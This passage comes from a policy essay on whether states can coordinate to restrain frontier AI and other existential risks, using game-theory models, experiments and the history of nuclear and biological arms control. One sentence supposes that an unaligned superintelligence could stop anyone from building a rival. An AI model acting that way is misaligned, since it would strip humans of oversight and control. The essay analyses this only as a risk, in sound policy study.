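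Suppose a holdout has a 2 per cent chance of releasing a pathogen that could end humanity, and defences elsewhere would stop nine out of ten such pathogens in time. The holdout then adds 0.2 per cent to existential risk. How far to trust the nine-out-of-ten figure depends on the pathogen. One with delayed symptoms might reach every country before anybody knew to close a border, and any survivors might be unable to rebuild.

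Weak links are harder to offset with AI. A single unaligned superintelligence might stop anyone from building a rival capable of opposing it, and there is no obvious equivalent of stockpiles or quarantines after that point. If so, the caution of nine developers could fail to protect anyone once a tenth built such a system.

The usual objection is that very few states can build frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, because it takes huge numbers of specialised chips. A government without these chips can refuse to sign anything without changing the risk. The formula should therefore take the minimum over only the capable states, perhaps two or three instead of nearly two hundred. But more states could become capable as computing gets cheaper and training more efficient, or overnight if someone stole a finished model. An agreement that has enough members at first might therefore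 need more ten years later.

The order in which states reach superintelligence matters too. A holdout five years behind the leaders cannot cause the catastrophe for five years, and the others may be able to prepare in that time. Knowing how to align an AI system is also more like a best-shot good. If one country found a method and gave it away, a holdout would have good reason to use it, since few governments want to lose control of their own AI systems. But the method would not stop a government from using an obedient superintelligence to seize power over everyone else.

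### Ten states and one holdout

How much danger a holdout keeps alive can be seen in a simple example. Suppose that ten states each carry a 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that the chances are independent. If p₁ is the first state's chance, p₂ the second's and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

which comes to 18.3 per cent. An agreement lowers each member's risk to 0.1 per cent. The table shows what happens if all ten join and if one stays out, first when the states are equally dangerous and then when the holdout is a large state that carries 10 per cent on its own.

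| | Ten equal states | One large state and nine others |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 18.3% | 25.0% |
| All ten join | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Nine join, one stays out | 2.9% | 10.8% |

With ten equal states, one holdout nearly triples the risk that would remain if all ten joined, but the other nine still achieve about 89 per cent of the reduction that all ten could achieve. When the large state stays out, the other nine achieve only about 59 per cent.

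The total risk cannot fall below the holdout's own risk. Even if the nine members cut theirs to zero, the total would still be 2 per cent in the equal case and 10 per cent in the other. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of an agreement. Five small holdouts at 2 per cent each, with five members at 0.1 per cent each, leave a total of 10.1 per cent, about as much as the single large holdout. The sceptic's first premise holds in this example, since no agreement without the holdout can reduce the total to 1 per cent.

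When independent risks are small, the combined risk is close to their sum. Ten risks of 2 per cent each give a combined risk of 18.3 per cent, compared with a sum of 20. So restraint in this example behaves more like an aggregate-effort good than a weakest-link one, except that a member cannot reduce its own risk below zero to offset another's.

The result changes if the risks depend on one another. Suppose all ten states are considering the same design for a superintelligence, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the design is lethal no matter who builds it. Each state's own risk is still 2 per cent, but the total is also 2 per cent, whether one state goes ahead or all ten do. If nine hold back, the tenth keeps the risk just as high, which makes it a weakest link in the strict sense. For any set of individual risks, the total lies between the largest of them and their sum. The total for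 AI is probably nearer the lower end than the total for laboratory accidents, because AI developers share methods and might share the same mistake.

A holdout can also change how the others behave. If the nine members responded by cutting corners, and each one's risk rose back to 1 per cent, the total in the equal case would be 10.5 per cent instead of 2.9. Forbidden work might also move to the holdout's territory, as polluting industry can. If that doubled the holdout's risk to 4 per cent, the total would be 4.9 per cent. But a holdout that had been cutting corners only to keep up with its rivals might slow down once they stopped. If its risk halved to 1 per cent, the total would fall to 1.9 per cent.

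### What remains when every government cooperates

Even the complete agreement leaves 1 per cent. In the real world, some of the remaining risk would come from accidents, since a careful laboratory can leak a pathogen and a careful developer can misjudge an AI system. Some would come from nature. The Global Priorities Project reports estimates that volcanic eruptions large enough that they might cause an existential catastrophe happen about once every 30 million years, with enormous uncertainty. No treaty can stop an eruption, but governments could work together on better predictions and on foods that grow without sunlight, which would help the survivors. They could do even less about a gamma-ray burst, a beam of radiation from space that might destroy much of the ozone layer, but bursts powerful enough to threaten extinction probably reach the Earth only about once in 200 million years.

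The remaining danger comes from people who do not answer to any government. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) find that some terrorists have wanted to destroy humanity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hoping to start an apocalyptic war. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed thirteen people and injured thousands. RISE, a radical environmental group, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group it considered enlightened, so it would presumably have avoided any method that left the planet uninhabitable.

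Kallenborn and Ackerman think that a few of the world's 8 billion people almost certainly want to end the world. But a lone individual would find this much harder than a group would, and a group's members would have to share the aim, which few ideologies promote. The most likely candidates are apocalyptic religion and a form of environmentalism that regards humans as a disease. A third is the philosophical view that ending all life would be the surest way to end suffering, although no violent group has yet openly adopted it.

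Kallenborn and Ackerman consider engineered microorganisms the only existing weapons that terrorists could even plausibly use to cause extinction directly. The skill needed to make them is falling. In 2017 researchers working with the drug company Tonix synthesised the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to humans. Terrorists might also sabotage a measure protecting everyone, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, or cause so much disruption that governments neglected a larger danger. Such attacks would need only modest abilities but would lead to existential harm only in very unusual circumstances. Overall, Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood of existential harm from terrorism to be extremely low, at least in the near to medium term.

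That judgement could change if dangerous tools became cheap. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe, and the chances were independent, the risk would be about 63 per cent a year. Government cooperation would still matter, because police and regulators can limit who obtains the tools. But one state that sheltered such people, or could not control its own territory, would again weaken that protection for every other state.

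Nobody in this group needs to be malicious. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, imagine several agents who all care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each relies on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the laboratory that goes ahead with a dangerous experiment is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

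The problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. Suppose that an experiment is too dangerous to run, and that each laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. The chance that the experiment takes place rises from 5 per cent with one laboratory to about 40 per cent with ten that judge independently. A treaty that only committed every government to act responsibly would not prevent this, because any laboratory that ran the experiment would believe it was acting responsibly.

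*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom et al., 2016) proposes a principle that would discourage agents from going ahead alone. They might instead share their evidence and decide as a group. But giving every agent a veto would let one mistaken agent block a useful action. If ten governments each had a veto and an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a useful safeguard, the safeguard would be blocked about 40 per cent of the time.

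*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the principle does poorly against the historical record, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede. People who acted without general approval have often done a great deal of good. This is a fair reason not to require consensus for every new technology, but it carries less weight for actions that could end humanity, because the record contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

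## Why might a large state refuse, and what could change its mind?

A government may understand the danger of a technology well and still refuse to restrain it, because it hopes other states will deal with the danger or fears what a rival would do while it holds back. Sceptics of coordination think other states are helpless against such a refusal. Whether they are depends a good deal on why the government refuses, since an offer that persuades one government may not persuade another.

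### Five reasons for refusal

Free riding, or leaving the work to others, is the motive economists discuss most. A state that free rides still wants the agreement to succeed, so money or penalties may be enough to get that state to join.

States that fear losing ground to a rival are harder to buy off. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) writes a state's security as

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

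where ψ, the rivalry coefficient, measures how much the rival's strength worries it. Suppose that a pause costs a state 10 units of capability and that ψ is 1. If it pauses alone, its security ends up 10 units lower than if it had kept going. If both pause, each loses 10 units and the two losses cancel out. The paper concludes that rivalry drives both sides to take less care than would be best for the world. But its formula also implies that a state worried only about its relative position gives up nothing in an equal pause, provided it can be sure that the pause really is equal.

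A large state often refuses because it cannot be sure its rivals will comply. It may want mutual restraint and still not sign, because a rival could cheat in secret or the rival's next government might abandon the agreement. To change its mind, the state needs a way to check what the rival is doing and enough warning to respond, which payment would not provide.

Some governments do not believe in the danger, or believe in it only in the abstract. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, ask why campaigners have failed to get nuclear weapons and climate change treated as threats to all humanity. Campaigners warn that humanity's time could run out, whereas policy makers tend to assume that global threats will simply continue. A government that thinks this way sees only drawbacks in an agreement. Better evidence or a frightening accident might change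 its mind.

A government may also believe the danger is real but be unable to act on it because of domestic politics. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the actors within a country play "nested games" of their own. The party in power in the United States faces a presidential election every four years, which rewards short-term results even when they conflict with the country's long-term interest. Companies may lobby against limits on their business, and legislators may object that letting foreign inspectors into private laboratories violates national sovereignty. A less intrusive agreement might satisfy them, but its inspectors would detect fewer violations.

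A state can have several of these motives at once, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which matters most. For example, a government that wants to free ride has good reason to say that it cannot trust other states.

### Rivalry and national security

The case against global control of AI draws on several of these motives. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, argues that bans and pauses are futile because many nations would never agree to give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were gaining them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. On the same day the British government announced a plan to speed up growth through AI. The United States had recently passed the CHIPS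 and Science Act to fund advanced computing, China was investing heavily, and any of the three governments might have been spending more in secret.

Thierer also doubts that any global body could persuade all leaders to open their countries' laboratories to constant surveillance. Scientists would worry about losing trade secrets, and the monitoring system could become a tool of repression. States that signed might cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. He wants the United States to keep talking to other governments while making sure it has the same capabilities as its adversaries.

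Thierer's evidence shows that governments want AI, but it doesn't show that they would refuse every limit on it. A government can pay for chips and a supercomputer and still agree not to build superintelligence. Thierer stresses that researchers can do AI work at home on ordinary hardware, but they can't build frontier systems that way, and a treaty could leave home research unrestricted. His recommendation might also help cause the refusals he predicts. If the United States insists on matching every adversary, its adversaries have the same reason to insist on matching it.

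The political scientist Nathan Sears asked more generally why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action to protect humankind, in a dissertation summarised on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He started from securitization theory, which studies how leaders turn an issue into a security priority by presenting it as a threat to survival. He called the process macrosecuritization when the threat is to humanity as a whole. No world authority exists to speak for humanity, so its success depends on whether the great powers agree.

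Sears argues that great powers can cooperate when a technology is presented as a threat to everyone, but that leaders put national power ahead of human survival when it is presented as something the enemy might get first. Which description prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much domestic influence people with a stake in the issue have, and what political leaders believe. Sears studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He concluded that macrosecuritization, the treatment of a danger as a threat to all humanity, fails when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat.

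This agrees with Thierer about the main obstacle but not about whether it is permanent, since leaders' beliefs and the balance of power both change. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, likewise argues that the language of national security gives rival powers a justification for nuclear deterrence and hides the case for protecting humanity, and proposes restoring relations between the great powers. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats the atomic bomb as a case of states adopting a dangerous technology and then becoming locked into it. If AI follows the same course, a state may be easier to win over before its armed forces depend on AI.

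### Why broad treaties may achieve little

Free riding can keep a treaty small even when states are not rivals. The standard demonstration is Barrett's (1994) *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. A self-enforcing agreement is a treaty that each party prefers to keep even though no higher authority can force it to.

In Barrett's model, identical countries each decide whether to sign a treaty. Those that sign choose the level of restraint that is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. If a country leaves, the remaining members choose again, based on what is best for the smaller group. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

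In a simplified version, each of 100 countries either holds back or does not. Each one that holds back loses c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If c is more than 1, no country holds back alone. A group of k members gains from holding back only if k is at least c, so the stable treaty has the smallest number of members that is at least c.

If restraint costs each member 2.5, each country in a group of three gets 3 − 2.5, or 0.5. If one left, the other two would each get 2 − 2.5, or −0.5, by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing. Each member therefore stays. A fourth country would get 4 − 2.5, or 1.5, by joining, but it gets 3 by staying outside and benefiting from the members' restraint, so it doesn't join.

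| Cost to each country that holds back | Members of the stable treaty | World's net gain if all 100 held back | World's net gain under the stable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 9,750 | 292.5 |
| 50.5 | 51 | 4,950 | 2,524.5 |
| 97.5 | 98 | 250 | 245 |

The treaty with 98 members is stable, but its members have almost nothing to gain from cooperating. Only three countries sign when the potential gain is largest. In Barrett's full model, where countries choose how much to restrain themselves, a large membership is again stable only when complete cooperation would improve little on what countries would do anyway.

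Each member stays in a treaty because the others would abandon restraint if it left. When the benefits of restraint far outweigh its burdens, a treaty is worth having, but that threat isn't credible. If one of 100 members left, the other 99 would still gain by holding back, so they would continue, and the state that left would still benefit from their restraint.

Several assumptions produce this result. The countries are identical, so none is large enough to want restraint for its own sake. Members can punish a deserter only by relaxing their own restraint, and only when that suits them. They cannot fine it, pay it or cut off its trade. Each country that joins adds the same benefit, an assumption that fits climate change much better than a danger that any one capable state could cause. The model also has 100 countries. If only three states can build superintelligence and each loses 2.5 by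 holding back, the stable treaty includes all three. Barrett's result is therefore weaker evidence against an agreement among a few AI powers than against a global climate treaty.

### When nobody knows where disaster begins

A catastrophe may also come all at once when restraint falls below some level, which would change the incentives. Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, giving €40 to each student in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost it all with a probability they had known from the start.

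Five of ten groups reached the target when failing meant a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. One did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. The last result is unsurprising, because at 10 per cent a player who paid a fair share kept €20, whereas one who paid nothing into a failing group kept €36 on average. At 90 per cent, paying nothing left only €4 on average, yet half the groups still failed. A shared interest in avoiding disaster was a strong motive, but it did not always get a group to the target.

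Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, tested what happens when players do not know how much they must contribute to prevent a disaster. In groups of ten, each player could contribute up to 20 chips. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Players could suggest targets and make pledges, but the pledges were not binding. When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, about eight groups in ten avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, groups almost always contributed so little that the loss was nearly certain.

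The arithmetic explains most of this. If the threshold is 150 and the others have contributed 149, one more chip averts disaster and saves the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player. With the €0.05 return, the chip is worth €0.20 to the player who pays €1 for it and €2 to the group as a whole, so uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination problem back into a free-rider problem.

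This seems to conflict with *All It Takes Is One*, which found that uncertainty about the threshold did not affect contributions when the result depended on their total. The width of the uncertain range may explain the difference, since Barrett and Dannenberg found in later experiments that groups often succeeded when the range was narrow. For AI the range is very wide, because nobody knows at what level of capability developers would lose control. Research that narrowed the range might make refusal less attractive even if the danger proved no smaller than expected.

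### What happens in a race

In these games nobody gains by being more reckless than the others, but developers of superintelligence might. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI works as intended and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster for everyone.

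Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any capabilities, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added d to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance when

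s = μ / (e × n)

so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. The table gives the risk for μ = 1, including the cases where teams know more.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
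| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. More teams usually increase it, but they can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When everyone can see the rankings, how careful the leader is depends on the size of its lead, and two nearly tied teams both have reason to cut corners.

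That result weakens the case for states being open about their AI programmes, but the teams in this model choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a growing chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

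Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can either race or keep pace with safety research, and they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, pacing is the only stable outcome, and in a middle range either can happen. Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year and that safety research advances at half the speed of a race. Pacing would give the firms 5 per cent growth without the danger, so both would be better off pacing if racing carried a hazard above 5 per cent a year. They might race anyway if the hazard is in the middle range, because each may expect the other to. Pacing does not depend on either firm being public-spirited, since both care only about their own profits.

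Other studies differ on which side is likely to be reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. If governments behave like these players, a leading state that wants a lagging rival to hold back may need to be cautious itself and avoid making the rival desperate.

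*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives another reason the number of competitors matters. It cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of its fixed resources into speed.

### When the cheater would lose too

A government that cheats on an AI agreement may destroy itself along with everyone else. That risk is missing from the prisoner's dilemma, the game sceptics usually have in mind, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Roussel and colleagues model the risk with two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses waits for full safety, so it moves more slowly but may still get there first. If a state that races gets there first, there is a 15 per cent chance in the model that nobody can control the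 result.

The outcome depends heavily on C, which measures how bad losing control would be relative to how good winning safely would be. The tables cover two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race where a small lead matters a lot (the model's σ is 0.1). Each cell gives the expected value for state A, then for state B, on a scale where a certain safe win is worth 100.

If losing control is only as bad as winning is good (C = 1):

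| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 6, 57 |
| **A races** | 57, 6 | 28, 28 |

If losing control is four times as bad (C = 4):

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | −31, 20 |
| **A races** | 20, −31 | −18, −18 |

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B pauses (57 against 50) or races (28 against 6), so both race and get 28 each. In the second table, A does better by pausing if B pauses (50 against 20) and by racing if B races (−18 against −31). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither state gains by cheating while the other keeps its promise, so two states that trust each other can keep an agreement without anyone to enforce it.

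Each state still needs to trust that the other will pause. At C = 4, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least about 31 per cent likely to do so. At C = 2, B must be about 79 per cent likely to pause. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once C exceeds about 1.6, but pausing is better whatever B does only when C exceeds about 8.9. Both cut-offs are lower if the prize is less valuable or if there is more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

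The problem can return when one state is ahead of the other. If the leader would beat the laggard 88 per cent of the time when both are equally cautious, and C is 2, the leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races. But the laggard would refuse to pause, because cutting corners is its best hope of winning.

The two governments may also disagree about how bad losing control would be. Suppose A thinks this harm, C, is 4 and B thinks it is 1. B will race whatever A does, and A will race because it expects B to. So one government that does not believe in the danger can ruin an agreement that a convinced government would have kept.

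*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches an even more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, when nearly all the benefit goes to the winner, the size of the shared danger has no effect on whether a player races, and a greater danger can even widen the range of conditions in which players race at an expected loss. A state that is certain its rival will go ahead cannot escape the danger by waiting, so it might as well try to win. The same logic applies in the second table, in the column where B races. The disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is therefore partly about whether a state's actions can affect its rival's choice. Verification and credible promises are meant to ensure that they can.

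Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to fear superintelligence more. They cite an October 2025 statement calling for its prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. They also cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed building it until developers had shown it to be safe and controllable, and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023. Another of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing frontier AI development, and that the leaders of several rival American companies supported him. However, company leaders cannot commit their own government to a slowdown, let alone China's.

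### What a large state would pay for its own safety

A large state may have good reason to act even if it gives no weight to foreigners or future generations, because so many of its own people are at risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's ordinary cost-benefit rules to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They consider a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, early detection of new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

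That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valued at $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays for the package immediately but sees the benefits only after ten years, and they discount those benefits by 7 per cent a year. The package is still worth at least $646 billion to the United States, of which $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. Their best guess is that it would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

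This weakens the free-riding argument for large states in particular. On the same assumptions, a country of 5 million people would gain only about $10 billion, so it would not pay for the package alone. Shulman and Thornley also imagine a measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points but costs $1 trillion. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile if at least one other country with as much at stake shared the bill.

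The calculation depends on the 0.1 points, which is a judgement, not a measurement. If the package is such a bargain, the United States should have bought it already, yet Shulman and Thornley think the country is seriously underspending. Self-interest evidently isn't enough when politicians doubt the danger or will have left office before the benefits arrive.

Unlike any of this spending, restraint on AI would also require the United States to give up something that a rival could then take. But the same method suggests that a state might accept a large sacrifice. If a reliable agreement lowered the risk of such a catastrophe over a decade by 5 percentage points, it would be worth about $32 trillion to the United States, roughly a year's output of its economy. That is a crude extrapolation, since economists derive the value of a life from choices about much smaller risks. The figure also depends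 heavily on how much a government believes the agreement would lower the risk. If officials expected a reduction of only 0.05 points, they would value the agreement at a hundredth as much.

### Tools for winning over a holdout

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty binds nobody until a certain number of states, or certain named ones, have ratified it. This reassures a government that fears holding back while its rivals carry on. It can also put pressure on free riders. In the example with 100 countries and a cost of 2.5, if the clause required all 100 to ratify, a country would get nothing if it refused and 97.5 if it joined.

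The clause is weak because the other 99 would still gain 96.5 each by going ahead without the holdout, so they would be tempted to rewrite it. A large holdout can count on this. If the danger can't be controlled without that state, the clause gives it a veto and an excuse to demand concessions, but if the treaty can start without it, the state faces no pressure to join. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will not mind if the treaty never takes effect.

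Side payments make joining more attractive, and they need not be money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can prefer to keep this bargain without outside enforcement. But when being first is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

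In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that expects its rival to pause gains only 7 by racing, so it would stay in the agreement for a benefit slightly larger than 7 that it would lose by cheating. If it expects its rival to race, it loses 22 by pausing, so the benefit would have to be larger than 22. Payments are hardest to use with a large competitor, because the payer may be strengthening a state it fears, and a government that expects AI to give it lasting dominance may refuse any payment that others can afford. Paying one holdout also encourages other states to threaten to leave.

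Trade penalties make it costly to stay out of an agreement. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries willing to adopt a minimum carbon price form a club and put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. He used a model that divided the world into regions to look for groups that no member would want to leave. Without penalties, he found no stable group that did much more than countries would do alone. With small tariffs, a large and effective club became stable, because exporting countries lost more by staying out than they saved. But higher carbon prices needed higher tariffs, and at the highest price it was hard to keep most countries in even with substantial tariffs. Governments have also used trade restrictions in an actual treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

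The tariff avoids Barrett's problem because members can punish an outsider without giving up their own restraint. But they must be willing to impose it, and a large state can retaliate. Members that depend on its market or exports may break ranks first. The penalty also has to outweigh whatever the holdout expects to gain by refusing. If its exports to the club make up 10 per cent of its national income, a 5 per cent tariff on them costs it about 0.5 per cent of that income. That might change a decision about carbon prices, but it would hardly move a government that expected superintelligence to transform its economy or feared that a rival would use it to dominate the world. Cutting off advanced chips would hurt such a state more than a tariff, as long as it could not make them itself.

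## What does the record of past agreements show?

Since 1945 large states have refused some agreements and broken others, as sceptics expect, but they have also kept agreements with rivals they feared. The cases differ mainly in how much each state had to give up and how easily others could catch it cheating.

### The first attempt to control the bomb

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect all countries for secret work. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

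The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks, and only then settle how to check on one another. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

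Historians disagree about how sincere either government was, but even if both were, each had a reason to refuse the other's plan, which would have required it to take the risk first. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its bomb project while the United States was still armed, and American scientists would have kept their knowledge after dismantling the bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret.

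### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

Twenty-two years later Gromyko signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty alongside the American ambassador, a scene pictured in Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015). The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons in return for a promise to work towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear sites. France and China joined only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

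In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are nine today. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, only North Korea withdrew from the treaty in its first fifty years, and no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But some members have tried. The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared sites during the 1980s and missed a secret bomb programme, which came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991.

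The most powerful members also pressured holdouts, though not consistently. For a time the American statesman Henry Kissinger secretly advised Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify, because holding out would keep China unsure of Japan's intentions. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Kissinger changed his advice, and the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from states that had not ratified. Japan ratified in 1976.

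Defense One took the treaty's first decades as proof that multilateral agreements can make the world safer. That seems right about the spread of nuclear weapons, but the two superpowers were mostly restraining other countries. Both wanted fewer nuclear states but kept their own large arsenals, which account for most of the existential risk from nuclear war.

### How far the superpowers restrained themselves

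The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. It has since fallen to roughly 12,000, but treaties account for only part of the decline. The first limits, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. Both sides put several warheads on each missile, and the total kept rising for another fourteen years.

Later agreements made deeper cuts. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, which eliminated a whole class of weapon. START I, in 1991, reduced long-range forces. But in the same year Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections. The Cold War was ending, so both governments might have made large cuts even without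 the treaties.

Verification improved over the same period. At first each side relied on satellites, which could show how many missile silos the other had but not what was inside them. The INF Treaty added inspections on each other's territory. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that an agreement's viability may depend on whether states can detect a significant violation, whether they detect it in time, and how they respond.

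Responses to alleged treaty violations have varied. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Moscow admitted the violation six years later and dismantled the radar. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

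New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had proposed that both sides keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump did not take this up (Arms Control Association, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, 2026). The two countries may now increase their deployed strategic warheads for the first time in more than 35 years.

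The Trump administration wants a nuclear arms agreement that includes China. China had about 600 warheads in 2025 and has resisted joining talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. If China's arsenal keeps growing, cuts by the other two countries may no longer be enough.

### A ban that nobody could check

The sceptic's best example of cheating is the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents, but it then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Eventually tens of thousands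 of people were working on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other agents.

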